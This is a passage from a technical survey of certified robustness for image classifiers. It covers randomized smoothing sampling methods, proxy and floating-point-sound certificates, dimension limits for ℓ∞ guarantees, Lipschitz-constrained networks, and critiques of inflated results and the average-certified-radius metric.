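Voráček's other method is based on betting. To test a candidate value p, we imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each vote, splits all of it between "A" and "not A". The gambler splits the money according to the share of A votes so far, adjusted slightly towards one half. Money on "A" pays 1/p times the stake if the vote is A, and money on "not A" pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake otherwise. If p is the true value of p_A, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/η is at most η. We can therefore rule out p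 once the money reaches 1/η, which is 1,000 units here. In the running example, ruling out 0.841 takes roughly 700 votes.

Voráček compared both methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn. The table shows the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether an image is certifiably robust at a given radius.

| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Interval at set times | Betting |
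|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting saved 40 to 73 per cent here, but only 17 to 47 per cent when Voráček retrained the network and repeated the test. The low averages also depend on the question being asked. Both new methods needed about 200,000 copies to locate p_A within an interval of width 0.01.

Voráček also bounds the runner-up's probability p_B directly instead of replacing it with 1 − p_A. The two bounds must share the error probability η, but this loosens them only slightly, and in one test the average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

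### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy copies. They use the network's slopes at that image to approximate how noise would spread its scores. They replace this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They draw 100,000 lists from it, count how often label A has the highest probability, and put the Clopper-Pearson bound for that count into the usual radius formula.

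Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution is much faster than running a network. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-power computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds with a compact network.

However, the result is not a valid certificate for the smoothed classifier. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the Dirichlet approximation, not to p_A. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to their approximation of the scores when the spread is small. They don't bound the error from treating the network as linear around the image, and they subtract neither error from the radius. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28.

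Their own results show how large the error can be. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they certified 75.2 per cent of images at radius 1.0 with a network trained without noise. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues certified 0.0 per cent for the same type of network. A radius of 1.0 requires p_A above 0.977. If three quarters of the images met this condition, 100,000 noisy copies would have confirmed it for nearly all of them. The higher figure therefore comes from an error in the approximation rather than a better proof.

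The betting method, which does keep the guarantee, took 1.2 seconds per image in the same comparison on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet.

### Certificates that hold on average

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) also replace most of the sampling with a method that needs less computation, but they state and control the resulting errors. Their *proxy certificate* adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and accepts the prediction if its score is above a threshold.

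The threshold is set using 200 to 500 unlabelled images from the same distribution as future clean inputs. The full smoothing certificate is run on each image, and only the images it fails to certify can lead to a false approval. The threshold is the lowest one at which the proxy approves few enough of those images.

To keep false approvals to at most 5 per cent of all inputs, the limit on the calibration images must be lower than 5 per cent, because an attacker can raise the proxy's approval rate. The half-space bound sets this limit at Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) for attacks of size r. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7 per cent at r = 0.14 and 0.4 per cent at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08 per cent, which would take about 1,200 calibration images to establish, so the basic method gives no result.

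On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1 per cent of images and the proxy approved 56.1 per cent. The proxy needed one run of the network per image, while smoothing needed 1,950. Both methods used another 50 runs to find the label by majority vote. At radius 0.5, the gap was wider, with 54.7 per cent for smoothing and 29.0 per cent for the proxy. Using the proxy first and running the full certificate only on images it did not approve resulted in 72.4 per cent of images being approved at radius 0.14, with an average of 829 runs per image, including those used to find the label.

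The guarantee is *marginal*, which means that it holds on average over inputs:

P(the attack changes the label and the proxy approves) ≤ 0.05.

The probability is over the clean image, the calibration images and the noise, and the attacker may choose the worst change for each image. The marginal guarantee is weaker in several ways than a certificate for one input.

- It makes no promise about any particular image. Under ordinary smoothing, every image has a chance of at most η of getting a wrong certificate. Under the proxy, an attacker may be able to change an image's label and get it approved almost every time, as long as such images are rare. If a class makes up 4 per cent of inputs, the guarantee allows the proxy to fail on all of them.
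- The 5 per cent is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. At radius 0.5, where the proxy approves 29 per cent of images, up to 17 per cent of approvals could be false.
- It depends on the data. If future clean images come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies, whereas an ordinary certificate holds for any image.
- It averages over possible calibration sets, so the error rate for one particular set can exceed 5 per cent. In one experiment at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.8 per cent.

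The measured rates were usually well below the 5 per cent limit, at 2.3 per cent for radius 0.14 and 0.3 per cent for radius 0.5. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs to certify fully. The 5 per cent limit is closer to an exception share γ than to η, because it restricts how common the bad inputs are rather than how likely the procedure is to fail on each one.

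### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proof of the certified radius assumes that the noise can take any real value, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers and rounds after every addition. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits.

Rounding can break the proof because it may leave a trace of the original image in the noisy copies. Suppose a computer could produce noise only in multiples of 0.01. Every noisy copy of a pixel with value 0.500 would have 0 as its third decimal, and every noisy copy of a pixel with value 0.505 would have 5. A network that returns A when the third decimal is 0 and B otherwise would label every copy of the first image A and every copy of the second B. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the procedure would certify a radius of 1.91, although a change of 0.005 alters the label. True Gaussian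 noise would spread the third decimal almost evenly over the ten digits, so the network would return B for about nine-tenths of the noisy copies of either image. The exact smoothed label of both images is therefore B, and the certificate for A is false.

Real computers leave such traces in much less significant digits, and an ordinary image classifier is unlikely to rely on them. But the theorem is meant to hold for every base classifier, including one that does. Voráček and Hein (2023) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that the standard procedure can issue false certificates because of these traces.

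The repair is to round the noisy image to a fixed grid before the network sees it, and to count this rounding as part of the base classifier. The theorem still applies, because it allows any base classifier. The computer then has to draw the rounded values with the correct probabilities. For a pixel with value x and a grid with spacing h, the grid point g has probability

Φ((g + h/2 − x)/σ) − Φ((g − h/2 − x)/σ).

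A program can sample from this distribution exactly, using random bits and whole-number arithmetic, so it never has to add a rounded Gaussian number to the image.

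## How large the certified radii are, and why they shrink in high dimensions

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues reached 71 per cent in 2022 with the same proof and a better network. But a change of ℓ2 norm 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, moves each colour value by only a third of one brightness level.

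### Reading a curve of certified accuracy

Most papers plot certified accuracy against radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and can only fall as the radius grows.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this curve from robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and that are in fact robust. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

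If the certificates are correct, the exception share γ on the test images is at most 1 minus the certified accuracy. γ may be lower, because a misclassified image with a stable prediction reduces certified accuracy without adding to γ.

The area under the curve is the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. This average doesn't show how the radius varies across images. For example, a model that certifies every image at 0.5 has the same average as one that certifies half the images at 1.0 and the rest not at all.

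Many papers train several models with different noise levels and report the best result at each radius, so no single model achieves all the reported figures.

### Why one noise level cannot suit every radius

With two labels, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Doubling σ would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but more noise makes the image harder to recognise, so p_A falls. Suppose noise affects an easy image and a hard one as follows.

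| Noise level σ | Easy image, p_A | Easy image, radius | Hard image, p_A | Hard image, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 | none |

The easy image does best at σ = 0.5 and the hard one at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0 the model probably mislabels the hard image, which lowers the curve even at radius 0.

At small radii, p_A only has to be a little above one half, so the best σ is the one that leaves the most images recognisable. But a radius of 1.0 requires p_A to be above 0.99997 with σ = 0.25, above 0.977 with σ = 0.5 and above 0.841 with σ = 1.0. The finite sample also limits the radius. With 10,000 noisy copies and a certification error of 0.001, it cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

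Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage. The last two columns are for methods that choose σ separately for each image.

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual Randomized Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
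| 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 17.0 |

The column for σ = 0.5 drops to zero at radius 2.0 because sampling can't certify a radius above 1.6 at that noise level. At every smaller radius listed, its values are higher than those for σ = 1.0.

### Removing the noise before classifying

The two fixed-σ columns use the method of Carlini and colleagues. A diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy in a single step, and an existing image classifier labels the result. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier f, so it applies when f is the denoiser followed by the classifier.

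At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The diffusion method certifies 52.4 per cent with 10,000 copies. Both use the same formula for the radius, so the whole gain comes from a network that recognises noisy images more reliably. Sun and colleagues also use a much larger network, with a denoiser of 552 million parameters and a classifier of 305 million, whereas Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million.

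### A separate noise level for each image

The best σ differs between images, but letting the system choose σ for each image can break the proof. Suppose the system picks σ = 0.5 for the stop sign and certifies a radius of 0.64. If an attacker's change makes the system pick σ = 1.0 instead, the certificate no longer applies, because it covers only the classifier with σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate survives if σ stays constant within the certified ball. Inside that ball the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier. They make σ constant by applying smoothing twice:

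1. A smaller network, smoothed with its own fixed noise, chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The usual procedure certifies a radius within which this choice cannot change.
2. The main classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, labels the image and receives its own certified radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

If the choice of σ is certified up to a radius of 0.4 and the label up to 0.64, the image gets the smaller radius, 0.4. Either step may fail, so each is allotted half of the total certification error.

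Training the first network requires the best σ for each training image. Sun and colleagues estimate it from only 100 noisy copies at each candidate noise level. A σ close to the best one often gives a certified radius almost as large, so they train on soft targets that give more weight to noise levels with larger certified radii.

On ImageNet, they report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Multiscale is an earlier method that always picks the largest σ that yields a certificate. At radius 0.5, the gain is from 55.8 to 60.6 per cent, or 4.8 points.

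At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels certifies more images than Dual Randomized Smoothing, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only for their own method. On CIFAR-10, fixed noise with σ = 0.5 also does better at radius 0.5, where it certifies 49.5 per cent of images and Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies 45.3 per cent. Dual Randomized Smoothing leads on CIFAR-10 only at large radii. At radius 1.75, for example, it certifies 8.8 per cent and the best fixed level certifies 7.3 per cent.

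Its advantage is that a single system covers the whole range. With fixed noise on ImageNet, a user who picks σ = 0.5 can certify nothing at radius 2.0, and one who picks σ = 1.0 loses 13 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Fixed noise is the better choice when the radius that matters is known in advance.

### Results for Lipschitz-constrained networks

The main weakness of networks with a small built-in Lipschitz constant has been their accuracy on large datasets.

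In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built BRONet, a network that uses a kind of orthogonal layer that needs less computation. They also changed the training loss so that it stops rewarding increases in margins that are already large, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and can't have a large margin on every image. On CIFAR-100 this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

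Trained with two million synthetic images, BRONet certified 40.7 per cent of ImageNet test images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 21.6 per cent at 108/255 (about 0.42). These fractions are the conventional radii for Lipschitz networks.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. It updates each orthogonal matrix so that it stays orthogonal, instead of building it from unconstrained numbers, and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. It certified 41.2 per cent of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 and 22.4 per cent at radius 1.0.

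The LipNeXt paper cites an earlier record of 14.2 per cent at radius 1.0, from a network with 51 million parameters. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 percentage points at that radius. In smaller tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network kept improving results, but going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

The trade-off between accuracy and radius also appears here, although there is no noise. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each radius. The one trained for 0.14 classified 57.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the one trained for 1.0 only 41.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, an older network called AOL certifies 49.0 per cent of images at radius 0.42, compared with 45.9 per cent for LipNeXt trained on the same data, but AOL's accuracy on unaltered images is ten points lower. Adjusting the noise is therefore one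 way to choose a balance between accuracy and radius, but noise is not the only cause of the trade-off.

### The figures side by side

The next table gives radii in the ℓ2 norm and certified accuracy in per cent. M stands for million parameters. Sun and colleagues measured the results for diffusion denoising and Dual Randomized Smoothing.

| Data | Method | Base model | Noisy copies | Radii | Certified accuracy |
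|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 0.5; 1.0 | 49; 37 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 305M classifier, 552M denoiser | 10,000 | 0.5; 1.0 | 64.4; 52.4 |
| ImageNet | Dual Randomized Smoothing | same models, plus a ResNet-50 to choose σ | 10,000 | 0.5; 1.0 | 60.6; 48.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, synthetic data added | 86M | none | 0.14; 0.42 | 40.7; 21.6 |
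| ImageNet | LipNeXt, one network per radius | 2,000M | none | 0.14; 1.0 | 41.2; 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 0.5; 0.75 | 43; 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoising, best σ | 87M classifier, 50M denoiser | 10,000 | 0.5; 0.75 | 57.0; 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual Randomized Smoothing | same models, plus a ResNet-110 to choose σ | 10,000 | 0.5; 0.75 | 45.3; 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, synthetic data added | 68M | none | 0.28; 0.42 | 67.4; 54.5 |
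| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, synthetic data added | 512M | none | 0.28; 0.42 | 68.6; 55.8 |

The diffusion and Dual Randomized Smoothing rows are directly comparable within each dataset because they use the same base models and number of copies. The two Lipschitz networks are comparable on CIFAR-10, apart from their size, but on ImageNet BRONet had extra data that LipNeXt lacked.

We can still compare smoothing with Lipschitz networks, because certified accuracy never rises with the radius. The two are close on CIFAR-10. Diffusion denoising certifies 57.0 per cent of images at radius 0.5, and so at least that share at 0.42, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent. SPLITZ, which combines the two approaches, does better than either, certifying 63.2 per cent at 0.5. On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead, certifying 52.4 per cent at radius 1.0 against 22.4 per cent for Lipschitz networks. One likely reason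 is that smoothing can use a strong pretrained classifier, while a Lipschitz network has to satisfy its constraint throughout training.

Differences of two or three percentage points in certified accuracy on ImageNet mean little when comparing smoothing methods. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, so most papers test on 1,000 images or fewer. With 500 images, sampling error alone is about 2.2 percentage points.

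### Figures that do not belong in the table

Several recent results look better than these but use different measures. Hong and colleagues, who give each pixel its own noise level, claim improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6 per cent. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 10 to about 28 per cent. Their certified region is an ellipsoid, which extends well beyond the largest ball inside it, so they also report the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid. In the earlier example with two noise levels, the largest ball inside the ellipsoid has radius 0.64, and the ball of equal volume has radius 0.91.

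*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims 8.5 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, and the standard certificate would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of an input to establish it, even with a unanimous vote, so the figure can't come from the standard procedure. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, the same paper claims 32.7 per cent, higher than every baseline it tested, but diffusion denoising reaches 34.8 per cent.

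Lin and colleagues' figure of 75.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 does not belong here either, because it uses an approximation of p_A.

A subtler error arises when a system discards some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the network has low confidence, and counts votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula isn't valid for the share of the remaining votes. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and label A gets 90 per cent of the remaining votes. Only 9 per cent of all copies were both kept and labelled A. The half-space proof limits how fast that 9 per cent can change, but it doesn't limit how fast the 90 per cent can change, because an attack can also change how many copies the system keeps.

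Their counterexample has one dimension and σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it lies below −1 or above 1, and labels it by its sign. For an input at −0.1, the negative label gets 57.6 per cent of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the shares of all copies, 18.4 and 13.6 per cent, in the two-probability formula gives

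(1/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

which is the true distance.

The error can be large. Khilji and colleagues examined a released CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only the noisy copies on which the network is more than 90 per cent confident. At radius 0.5, the faulty formula gives this classifier a certified accuracy of 60.1 per cent, while a valid calculation gives 32.0 per cent. Smoothing without the filter gives 39.2 per cent. They attacked 128 images and confirmed that the labels of 12 change inside the supposedly safe radius.

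### From straight-line distance to single pixels

The ℓ2 guarantee shrinks when we translate it into the ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker changes each of an input's d numbers by a, the total change has ℓ2 norm a√d. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore protects against ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d.

An ImageNet image has d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, or 0.66 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the same ℓ2 radius gives 4.6 levels. Protecting an ImageNet image against changes of 8 levels, a common setting in tests of attacks, would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With p_A = 0.9, this requires Gaussian noise with σ = 9.5, more than nine times the range from black to white.

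The formula for the ℓ2 radius does not include the dimension, and the radius need not shrink as images grow. At σ = 0.5, diffusion denoising correctly classifies 73.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 74.4 per cent of ImageNet images. At radius 1.0, it certifies 28.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and 52.4 per cent of the ImageNet images, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels.

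Cohen and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. High-resolution images can withstand more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, and a network can average over them. If we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block, averaging each block recovers the original image and halves the noise, so the network can tolerate twice the σ with the same p_A. The ℓ2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. It would fall only if the extra pixels did not help against the noise.

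### Why other noise does not help

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm. To judge fairly whether noise of another shape suits ℓ∞, we have to hold the standard deviation of each number fixed. For example, Hong and colleagues list noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose certified ℓ∞ radius is λ × log(1/(2(1 − p_A))). The formula has no d in it, but for a fixed λ, the noise grows with the dimension, and the standard deviation of each number is about λd/√3. The table uses the formulas that Hong and colleagues list to compare noise shapes for ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and p_A = 0.9.

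| Noise | Certified ℓ∞ radius, in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.42 |
| Density exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) | 0.0024 |
| Uniform on a cube | 0.0015 |

Both alternatives are more than a hundred times worse than the Gaussian. In 2020 three groups proved that no noise does much better than the Gaussian. Their theorems have different assumptions, but one short argument shows why they are true.

Let the noise Z have any mean-zero distribution that doesn't depend on the image, and let σ² be the average variance of its d coordinates. We want a base classifier that gives x the label A with probability at least 0.9, but whose most frequent label changes after a small ℓ∞ attack.

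The base classifier uses an arbitrary fixed list s of d signs, each +1 or −1. It subtracts x from its input, multiplies each coordinate of the difference by the corresponding sign, and averages the results to get T. It returns A if T is below some threshold t, and B otherwise.

On noisy copies of x, T is the average of the signed noise. If we choose the signs at random, the correlations between different numbers cancel on average, and the expected variance of T is σ²/d. So at least one list of signs gives a variance of σ²/d or less, and we use that list.

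Cantelli's inequality states that a random quantity with mean 0 exceeds k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). With k = 3 the bound is 0.1, so if t = 3σ/√d, the classifier returns A with probability at least 0.9, as required.

The attacker adds a to every number with a plus sign and subtracts a from every number with a minus sign. This change has ℓ∞ norm a and raises T by a. If a is slightly more than 4σ/√d, the classifier still returns A only when the averaged noise is more than one standard deviation below zero. By the same inequality with k = 1, this happens less than half the time, so the smoothed label changes to B.

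A certificate based only on p_A ≥ 0.9 has to hold for this classifier too, so its ℓ∞ radius can't exceed 4σ/√d. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the limit is 1.3 brightness levels. Reaching 8 levels requires a standard deviation of at least 3, whatever the shape of the noise. For other values of p_A, the 4 becomes 1 + √(p_A/(1 − p_A)).

Independent noise of a fixed shape does no better than Gaussian noise when d is large. T is then almost normally distributed, by the central limit theorem. A threshold of 1.28σ/√d, the same as the radius Gaussian noise provides, is therefore enough, and the label changes once a exceeds it.

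For an ℓp norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the same attack has norm a × d^(1/p), and the limit becomes 4σ × d^(1/p − 1/2). At p = 2 the limit is 4σ and does not depend on the dimension d.

The published theorems have the same dependence on d:

- *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, assumes that each number gets independent noise from the same distribution. Under this assumption the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2.
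- *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), by Blum, Dick and colleagues, allows any noise distribution that protects every base classifier. To certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99 per cent of the pixels.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* considers any certificate that uses only the label probabilities under noise. Such certificates can't give useful accuracy at ℓp radii much beyond d^(1/p − 1/2). The proof uses a property of norms called cotype, which concerns sums of vectors with random signs.

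All three limit what one can prove about every network with given label probabilities, but they do not show that real networks are fragile. The classifier in the proof averages 150,528 tiny differences in a carefully chosen pattern, and an ordinary image classifier may not do this.

They also do not apply to networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues state the margin certificate for any ℓp norm. In ℓ∞ it is margin/(2L), with no factor of √d, where L is the Lipschitz constant measured in that norm. But BRONet and LipNeXt control the ℓ2 constant, so their ℓ∞ radii shrink by √d, as those of smoothing do.

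### Asking more of the network

A smoothing certificate can exceed the limit only by using more than the label probabilities under one noise distribution, or by changing the problem. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, also measures how often the network returns A under a second noise distribution. The two probabilities together rule out some of the worst cases.

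The gain could be very large in theory. Suppose we knew that the network returns A everywhere in the ball around an ImageNet image that contains 90 per cent of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5 this ball has a radius of about 194. The half-space from the original proof is no longer possible, since it would cut through the ball. In the new worst case the network is wrong everywhere outside the ball. The noise mostly points sideways to the attacker's change, so a change of size r raises the typical squared distance from the centre only by r². Half the copies leave the ball once

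r² = 1.28 × σ² × √(2d),

which gives r ≈ 13, compared with 0.64 from p_A alone. This radius grows as the fourth root of d. For a related family of noise whose length varies more, Li, Zhang and colleagues prove growth in proportion to √d, which would cancel the loss in ℓ∞.

The difficulty is that sampling can't confirm that the network returns A everywhere in the ball. A network could return A throughout the ball except beyond a flat boundary 3.81σ from the image. Only 7 in 100,000 noisy copies fall beyond that boundary, so a sample of 100,000 misses them all with probability 0.001. Yet moving the image 3.81σ toward the boundary, or 1.9 here, puts half its noisy copies beyond it. As long as neither noise distribution spreads further than σ, a certified radius based on 100,000 sampled labels can't exceed 1.9, whatever the dimension. In their experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues certified consistently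 larger radii than earlier methods, but the gains were far smaller than a factor of √d.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), by Xia and colleagues, presents a method with almost the same name as that of Sun and colleagues but a different purpose. The method splits the image into two smaller images, for example by taking alternate pixels, adds noise to each and classifies each with a separate network. It then adds the two networks' probabilities for each label. This works because each smaller image still shows the whole scene.

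Suppose each network returns "stop sign" with probability 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.5. The smallest attack that changes the combined answer must push each half by 0.641, for a total ℓ2 norm of √2 × 0.641 = 0.91. That is better than 0.64, but ordinary smoothing can match it. If both networks are half-spaces, a single network that adds up their evidence before deciding returns "stop sign" with probability 0.965, and the usual formula also gives 0.91. The improvement here comes from combining two independent pieces of evidence, and splitting the image is only one way to do that.

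Xia and colleagues describe the benefit as a higher upper limit on the radius, proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d, where the two halves contain m and n numbers. With m = n = d/2, the sum is about 2.8/√d, so the new limit is almost three times as high but falls at the same rate as d grows. They also report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is a useful gain.

The filtering that Khilji and colleagues study could confine the noise to images the network handles well, but they do not claim that it overcomes the dimension barrier, and so far it has reduced accuracy. If the set of copies the system keeps is convex, the usual formula is valid for the remaining votes. For other sets, one needs either the shares of all copies or a proven limit on how widely the remaining noise spreads. Khilji and colleagues tested one filter with such a limit on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test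 set of 2,000 images in the same ten classes, with σ = 0.25.

| Method | Images certified at radius 0.2 | Images certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, using the shares of all copies | 725 | 0 |
| Filter, using the limit on the spread | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The limit on the spread recovers much of what the filter lost, but plain smoothing still certifies the most images.

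The masking method of Lyu and colleagues reduces the dimension. If masking leaves k pixel values, converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ in the second look divides the radius by √k instead of √d. With a tenth of the values left, the radius from the second look is about three times as large for the same noise. Masking helped much less on ImageNet photographs than on the mouth task because the evidence in the photographs is usually spread over much more of the picture, so fewer values can be masked.

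## What an (ε, γ) guarantee does not promise

A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" has ε = 0 and γ = 0 at every radius, but it gets every yield sign wrong.

### Stable answers can be wrong

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a noisy version of this classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the input. With σ = 0.5, the usual formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34.

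They also point out that you can't tell from a certificate whether someone has already altered the image, because the certified ball is centred on the image the system receives. Suppose the network in the running example has a flat decision boundary 0.64 from the stop sign. An attacker who moves the image 1.28 straight across the boundary gets an image that the network labels "yield sign" with probability 0.9. The system then certifies the wrong label with a radius of 0.64, the same as for the original image.

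The certificate is more useful if the attacker can move an image by at most α. When the received image has a certified radius above α, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the model gives both the same label. If that label is wrong, the model would have been wrong about the original too. So if a system rejects every image without such a certificate, an attack can't raise its share of wrong answers above its ordinary error rate, apart from sampling and rounding errors.

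Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can also help an attacker, who learns from them where no adversarial example can exist and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps mainly against attackers without a copy of the network, since anyone with a copy can compute the certificates.

The best way to address the problem of the constant classifier is to report certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, a constant classifier scores 10 per cent at every radius the sample size allows.

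The average certified radius is a less reliable check, even though it counts misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and η = 0.001. One always predicts the same class, while the other classifies every image correctly with p_A = 0.9. The table gives their average certified radii, and the last row extends the calculation to the usual sample size.

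| Noisy copies per image | Always the same class | Right about every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier scores higher with 100,000 copies because its votes are unanimous, and the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Certified accuracy at a single large radius can also favour the constant classifier. At radius 1.5, it scores 50 per cent and the other classifier scores 0. At radius 0, the scores are 50 and 100 per cent, so a report needs to show the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius.

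This bias has affected research. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the network and claimed a record, and found that seven based the claim on the average radius alone. On CIFAR-10, the training methods with the best averages gave lower p_A on hard images than plain training with noise did. They then set a new record for the average, partly by discarding the hard images during training. They recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test images instead of the average radius.

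### What an average over inputs hides

The exception share γ is also an average over the data. If γ is 5 per cent, a group that makes up a tenth of the data can have an exception share of 50 per cent if there are no exceptions elsewhere. For a group that makes up a share s of the data, the guarantee only limits the exception share to γ/s.

The remedy is to estimate γ separately for each group, but small groups need more test images. If a test set contains 50 images from a group and all are certified, the group's share of exceptions could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

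An attacker may also be able to choose the starting image. The definition of γ assumes that x comes from the data distribution and that the attacker chooses only the change to it. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may have hundreds of suitable pictures. With γ = 0.01, a random hundred of them have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one exception. An attacker with a copy of the network can look for exceptions before submitting anything.

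Certifying each image as it arrives avoids this problem but is slow. The operator should also allow for repeated attempts. With η = 0.001, an attacker who submits an uncertifiable image 1,000 times could get one false certificate on average. Lowering η to one in a million makes even one unlikely and hardly reduces the radius.

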